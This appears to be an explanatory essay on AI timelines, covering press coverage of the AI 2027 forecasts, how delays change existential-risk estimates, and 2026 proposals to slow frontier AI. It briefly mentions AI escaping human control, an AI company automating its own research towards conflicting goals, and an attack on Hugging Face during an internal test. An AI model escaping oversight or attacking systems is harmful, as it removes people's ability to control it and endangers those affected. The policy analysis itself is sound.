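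The newspapers were only partly to blame for the confusion. The group admits that it hadn't displayed its old medians very prominently, and it had put the year 2027 in the scenario's title. Alexander announced the scenario in an Astral Codex Ten post, *Introducing AI 2027*, with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but a blog post's subtitle reaches fewer people than a title.

The headlines turned forecasts of when AI will match the top experts into forecasts of when it will destroy humanity, which was a more important error than any wrong number. In the scenario itself, people die some years after 2027, and only in one of the endings. Yet the magazine Inc reported that Kokotajlo had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027". The trade press was a little more careful. TechCentral.ie's headline, *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026), is about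 arrival, but just beneath it the site announced that the "doomer scenario" had moved to 2030.

Expecting superintelligence later lowers the estimated risk of a catastrophe by a near date. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if superintelligence arrives, and thinks any catastrophe would quickly follow its arrival. If she lowers her chance of arrival by the end of 2030 from 65% to 50%, her estimate of the risk by then falls from 26% to 20%. If she is still 95% sure that superintelligence will arrive by 2100, her estimate of the risk by 2100 remains 38%. The Guardian's headline is defensible in this sense, since it says that the possible destruction will come later, not that it has become less likely. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the danger has shrunk.

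eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) makes the good news explicit. The forecaster's 40% might indeed fall if people had two more years to work on alignment, but this depends on what they do with the time, and a revised date can't show that. The headline also assumes that there is a danger to prepare for. Someone who agrees with LeCun has no reason to be relieved by a delay, and might be annoyed to wait longer for useful technology.

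Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median for AGI became about a year and a half earlier, leaving it only about a year later than his median when he published *AI 2027*.

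Almost all the reasons for the change were about programming. New models had continued a fast trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he lowered his standard for an automated coder from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to the same rate on tasks that take one year. The group also mentioned the rapid growth in revenue from AI programming tools.

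By the reasoning of the January headlines, the April revision shortened humanity's future by a year and a half. But none of the reasons for that revision concerns what goals advanced AI would have or whether people could control it. Anyone who took a delay in programming ability as evidence that AI was safe would also have to take the April revision as evidence that it was dangerous.

### When an early date makes the danger seem greater

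People who fear AI often make the same mistake in reverse. *AI 2027* is persuasive partly because its date is so close that readers can picture where they will be living and how old their children will be. This makes the danger feel more real, but the same events would be just as deadly in 2047.

The early date has a legitimate role in the scenario because it limits how much OpenBrain can prepare. The company has little time to understand its AI, and its rivals are close behind, so it takes a risk that it might not take with ten more years. A sceptic can accept that having less time to prepare increases the danger and still question whether preparation would take that long, or whether the AI would turn against people at all.

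Relying on a named year can also backfire if the year passes without AGI arriving. Kokotajlo's median in April 2025 was 2028, so he thought AGI would probably not arrive by the end of 2027, and its absence then would be only weak evidence against his timeline. If one forecaster had given AGI a 40% chance of arriving by then and another 5%, its failure to arrive would reduce the odds in favour of the first by about a third (60% divided by 95% is 0.63). People should then trust the first forecaster's dates somewhat less, but many would probably conclude that the danger was imaginary, because they had heard about the danger and the year together. Yudkowsky's failed prediction about nanotechnology still gives reviewers a reason to doubt his warnings about AI.

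LeCun told The Hub that Geoffrey Hinton, who like him and Bengio has won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, had an "epiphany" in the spring of 2023. By LeCun's account, Hinton had thought human-level AI might be 50 or 100 years away, then decided it was perhaps 20, and "all of a sudden" began to think about consequences that hadn't worried him before. LeCun said he had been thinking about those consequences for a long time and disagreed with Hinton.

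If LeCun's account is right, an earlier date made Hinton worry, but that doesn't mean he reasoned badly. A homeowner who learns that the river will probably flood this decade rather than next century may read about flood damage for the first time. What she learns would be just as true of a later flood. The new date gave her a reason to look into the damage, and she would be mistaken only if she thought an earlier flood would be a worse one.

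Hinton has since put the chance of catastrophe at 10–20%, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The Axios article gives no deadline for his figure, so readers can't tell how much he would lower it if he learned that AI was further off.

### Moving the date by twenty years

In The NESS's *The AI 2027 Scenario* (January 2026), a science blogger called the scenario in *AI 2027* unlikely but found its individual elements plausible. Other experts had mostly criticised the timeline, but he considered this a small criticism. "OK – add 20 years to the scenario," he wrote. "Does that make you feel much better?"

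His question can serve as a general test for arguments that use a date to show whether AI is dangerous. A reader can move the date by twenty years and see whether the conclusion still follows. The date should move later if the argument is that AI is dangerous because it is near, and earlier if the argument is that AI is safe because it is far off.

| Argument | With the date moved | Does the conclusion survive? |
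|---|---|---|
| No takeoff had begun by 2025, so the warnings were wrong | A rapid takeoff will begin in 2045, so the warnings were wrong | No |
| AGI will come in 2030 rather than 2028, so AI is less likely to destroy humanity | AGI will come in 2050, so AI is less likely to destroy humanity | Only if people use the time well |
| AI will stay less capable than people for a long time, so it is no threat (Mitchell) | AI will surpass people within a few years, so it is no threat | Only with her further argument about resilience |
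| Engineers will make advanced AI safe or not build it (LeCun) | The same, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050 | Yes |
| AI more capable than people could escape their control (Tegmark) | The same, whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050 | Yes |

Only part of *AI 2027* would still hold if the scenario were set in 2047. An AI company could still automate its own research, and the resulting system could still have goals that conflict with people's. But nobody knows whether the United States and China would be racing each other then, or whether researchers would have solved alignment. Changing the date shows which parts of the scenario depend on present circumstances.

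The test also helps with the shortest and most frightening claims, such as the former AI company employee's warning on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Someone who finds the warning much less alarming when "five years" is changed to "twenty-five years" should ask whether she has found a flaw in the argument or whether the number had frightened her.

Some arguments should weaken if superhuman AI is expected twenty years later. Tegmark said that companies couldn't have ten more years without regulation because superhuman AI might be only two years away. His conclusion was about urgency, so it should be weaker if the AI is 22 years away. An estimate of the risk by 2040 should also fall if arrival moves from 2035 to 2055. The twenty-year figure is arbitrary, and a shift of that size would make little difference to Ng's claim that evil AI is hundreds of years off.

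An argument can pass the test and still be wrong. LeCun's claim that engineers will keep advanced AI safe and Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that advanced AI will kill everyone both pass easily, though they can't both be right.

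## What the date decides about when and how to act

Some decisions about AI depend on when superhuman AI will arrive, and others only on whether it could be catastrophic. For example, Tegmark's demand for immediate regulation depends on how soon it will arrive, but his reasons for studying the danger do not. Governments and companies can also speed up AI development or slow it down, so people have to decide when superintelligence should arrive as well as predict when it will.

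### Which decisions need a date

People can decide that the danger is worth studying without a date, as long as catastrophe is a real possibility and there is some reason to think research could help. Astronomers look for dangerous asteroids without knowing when one might hit, even though the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at only about one in a million per century. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Ord's estimate to compare AI with other dangers.

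The choice of research methods depends on when superintelligence will arrive. If it is five years away, it will probably resemble today's AI, so experiments on today's models are likely to be useful. If it is forty years away, developers may build it with methods nobody has invented yet, and more general theory becomes a better use of researchers' time.

Slow projects lose value if AI arrives early. A scholarship that takes eight years to turn a student into an independent researcher will not produce one in time if AI arrives in five. *Consequences of AI timelines*, a wiki page for people who want to do good effectively, notes that this affects projects outside AI too. For example, a charity planning a forty-year school-building programme might plan differently if it expected AI to transform the economy in ten years.

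Emergency measures depend most heavily on the date. Halting the development of new models would be expensive in any year, but it would do far more good shortly before AI became dangerous than thirty years earlier.

### What to do first when the date is uncertain

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt gives two main reasons why people unsure of the date should favour work that would help if AI came soon. The first is that they have a better idea of what would be useful in that case. The second is that safety work has diminishing returns. If AI comes late, a richer world will have had decades to work on safety, so one more year of work adds little.

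Suppose there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives in five years, after people have done 1,000 person-years of safety research, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 30 years, after they have done 20,000. Suppose also that the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total. One more person-year is worth 20 times as much if superintelligence arrives early. Early arrival is a quarter as likely, so on average an extra person-year aimed at it is worth five times as much as one aimed at late arrival.

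A funder could therefore spend most of her money on early scenarios while expecting AI to arrive late, so her spending is not good evidence of her forecast. Cotton-Barratt also gives a reason to plan for a late arrival: people with more time can use slower strategies that produce more work in the end, such as recruiting and training others.

### Whether delay would lower the total risk

McAleese complains that most research treats the arrival of superintelligence as a fixed moment to predict, and asks instead which date would be safest. A delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it also postpones the protection that an aligned superintelligence could provide against other dangers, such as engineered pandemics.

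A little algebra shows when a year's delay is worthwhile. Let a₀ be the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if people build it now, and a₁ the chance if they build it a year later. Let b be the chance that something else causes an existential catastrophe during the year of waiting. For simplicity, assume that an aligned superintelligence would end all other dangers.

Chance of survival if people build it now = 1 − a₀

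Chance of survival if they wait a year = (1 − b) × (1 − a₁)

The second is larger than the first if

a₀ − a₁ > b × (1 − a₁)

So a year's delay lowers the total risk if it cuts the AI risk by more than it adds in other risks. The last factor makes this condition slightly easier to meet, because if another catastrophe hadn't destroyed humanity, AI might have done so anyway.

In this invented example, the AI risk starts at 20%. The first year of extra safety work cuts it by four percentage points, and each later year cuts it by half as much as the year before. Other dangers carry a 0.8% risk each year.

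| Years of delay | AI risk | Other risk while waiting | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.8% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 14% | 1.6% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 13% | 2.4% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 3.2% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 12.25% | 3.9% | 15.7% |

The best delay is three years. The third year cuts the AI risk by one point, but the fourth cuts it by only half a point, too little to offset the other dangers.

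McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003% a year, about 300 times smaller than that yearly reduction. If these were the only other dangers, waiting centuries to build a superintelligence would add little risk.

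The risks from other new technologies are a stronger reason not to wait. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and similar man-made dangers add up to about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that building superintelligence sooner might be safer if these dangers are greater than the danger from AI, or are growing. But the rule compares what changes in a year, not the totals. Spread evenly over a century, 8% is about 0.08 percentage points a year, so a one-year delay that cut the AI risk by one point would still be well worth it.

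But such risks may not arrive evenly. Suppose a cheap kit for making plagues will go on sale in 2035, and an aligned superintelligence could prevent its misuse. Delaying superintelligence from 2034 to 2036 would then expose people to the full danger of the kit. McAleese would prefer to slow down the other dangerous technologies as well, and to speed up protective ones. He also warns that computer chips may keep improving while AI research slows. Many more groups could then afford to build superintelligence, and some might not be able to afford a safety team.

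The weakest part of the calculation is the one point a year, which nobody has measured. McAleese says it is good enough to be within a factor of ten. If the true figure were ten times lower, the case for delay would be much less clear, and people who accepted every other number might still disagree about it.

### How the danger changes with the year of arrival

McAleese's guesses imply that the conditional risk would fall from 50% in 2022 to almost nothing in about 2072. Before 2025, someone polled forecasters online about how the risk depends on when AGI arrives. That person's own answers show a much slower decline.

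| When AGI arrives | Chance of arrival then | Risk of existential catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% |

The forecaster saw a 10% chance that alignment would be fairly easy, in which case the date would hardly matter, and a 20% chance that people would succeed mostly through hard technical work, for which extra time would probably help. The remaining 20% chance of success also depended on governments or companies slowing AI down. The forecaster wasn't sure a later arrival would make a slowdown easier, because by then the leading developers might not care about alignment.

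Between the mid-2030s and 2050, the forecaster's estimate falls by about a third of a percentage point a year. That is only a third of McAleese's rate, but it would still justify a delay if other dangers added 0.08 points a year.

However, these figures don't show what a deliberate delay would achieve. AGI might arrive after 2060 because it is very hard to build, or because governments held it back for thirty years. If it is hard to build, researchers might have little time to study the method that finally works. If governments hold it back, researchers could spend decades studying systems that are almost dangerous, but secret projects might also have decades to catch up.

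### The proposals of 2026

The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040*, published in July by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the group wants several companies in several countries to develop AI slowly and share everything except the models' weights, so that outsiders can check their work. Kokotajlo argues that a delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Planned Obsolescence calls the plan an arms control deal, since neither country would have to worry about the other cutting corners and racing ahead.

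AI would still transform society despite the delay. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by the mid-2030s. A reader of the announcement thought its politics were the weak point, because a government that believed superintelligence was coming would probably take over the AI companies.

Also in July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter known as "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a think tank, the letter asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. This is a more modest request than a ten-year delay, because a government can prepare to slow AI down without committing to it. IFP's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published on Noahpinion, agreed that AI was progressing rapidly towards doing AI research by itself. It expressed less certainty about how much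 this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be, but still recommended preparing, including by working with China on ways to verify an agreement. Someone unsure of the date can support this kind of preparation more easily than an immediate slowdown.

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that capabilities had to advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". He added that progress would still seem fast, and that people had to make good use of the time they gained. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* gives his two main reasons as AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face. The first is mostly about speed and the second mostly about alignment, so a reader could accept either without the other.

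Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them from the public would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test inside OpenAI.

Amodei followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) at the end of November. He argued that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. But he called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He suggested instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic would test a 14-day version.

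The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would gain. The first estimate in the table is from Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), and the others are from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A 15% cap on the computing power used to improve AI's capabilities, from January 2027 | A year, for the intelligence explosion |
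| A waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About two months, for the full automation of AI research |
| A waiting period of 14 days, kept throughout the takeoff | About two weeks, for the same milestone |
| Starting a large training run six weeks late | Two or three days, for dangerous capabilities |

At McAleese's rate of one percentage point a year, a two-month delay would lower the AI risk by about a sixth of a point. A delay just before AGI may lower it by more, because researchers will have better systems to study. Even so, Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and to resume only if China is determined to race.

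His group's proposals are urgent partly because of its timelines. On 10 November, AI Futures Project announced in the title of an update that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 could agree with the group about alignment and still see no need for a plan to delay it until 2040.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries about who would be in charge of a slowdown. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow down, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason not to let the industry police itself, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be less safe.

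### The lives lost to delay

If superintelligence could cure diseases and ageing, people it could have saved will die before it arrives. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that an aligned superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it immediately kills everyone instead, building it now increases average life expectancy when

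(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is below about 97%. But the calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while proposals such as *AI 2040* would only delay it. When Bostrom lets people choose the date, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers have the actual system to test.

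His model probably exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, which would be about 200 million of the world's eight billion people. But 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The constant rate gives the right average lifespan but far too many deaths in the first few years.

This can reverse the conclusion. To count ordinary deaths in the delay rule, let b be the share of people who die during the year of waiting. If the AI risk is about 50%, a year's delay must cut it by 1.3 points to be worthwhile at Bostrom's death rate, but by only 0.4 points at the real one. With McAleese's guess of one point, people should build superintelligence immediately in the first case and wait in the second. (This leaves out any improvement in the quality of life, which would often favour building it sooner.)

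Bostrom acknowledges that progress against ageing without superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, they would lose less from a 50-year delay than they now lose from a ten-year delay. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are already alive. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of which date would minimise existential risk. If future generations count too, a small reduction in the chance of extinction could be worth a long wait, as he argued in 2003.

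Some people reply that AI replacing humanity would not be an astronomical loss, because the AI systems might have valuable lives and build a civilisation of their own. It would still be terrible for everyone who died, but if most of the value of the future would survive, the deaths caused by a delay matter more in comparison. The argument depends on what the AI systems would be like. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi might fill the galaxy with computers and have no life worth living. In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many people have recently said they oppose handing the future over to AI.

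A pause could also backfire. Bostrom warns that if people pause too early and decide it was pointless, they may refuse to pause later, when it would help. A pause with an exemption for national security could push AI research into the military, and a temporary pause could become permanent. These objections apply to particular kinds of pause, and a well-designed agreement might avoid some of them.

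### Whether one country can afford to slow down

Competition between countries is the most common practical objection. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the call as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead. It estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If American companies released new models more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

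In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. That advantage could shrink if export controls on chips failed, and it would matter less if China pooled its computers and American companies didn't.

These estimates suggest that the United States could slow down briefly without losing its lead, but a lead of six or seven months, or even 14, would not last through a ten-year delay. The *AI 2040* plan therefore needs an agreement with China, and the date determines how long governments have to reach one. If superintelligence is likely in 2028, they would have to negotiate the agreement while still working out how to verify it. If it is likely in 2045, they could test verification methods for several years before asking anyone to stop.
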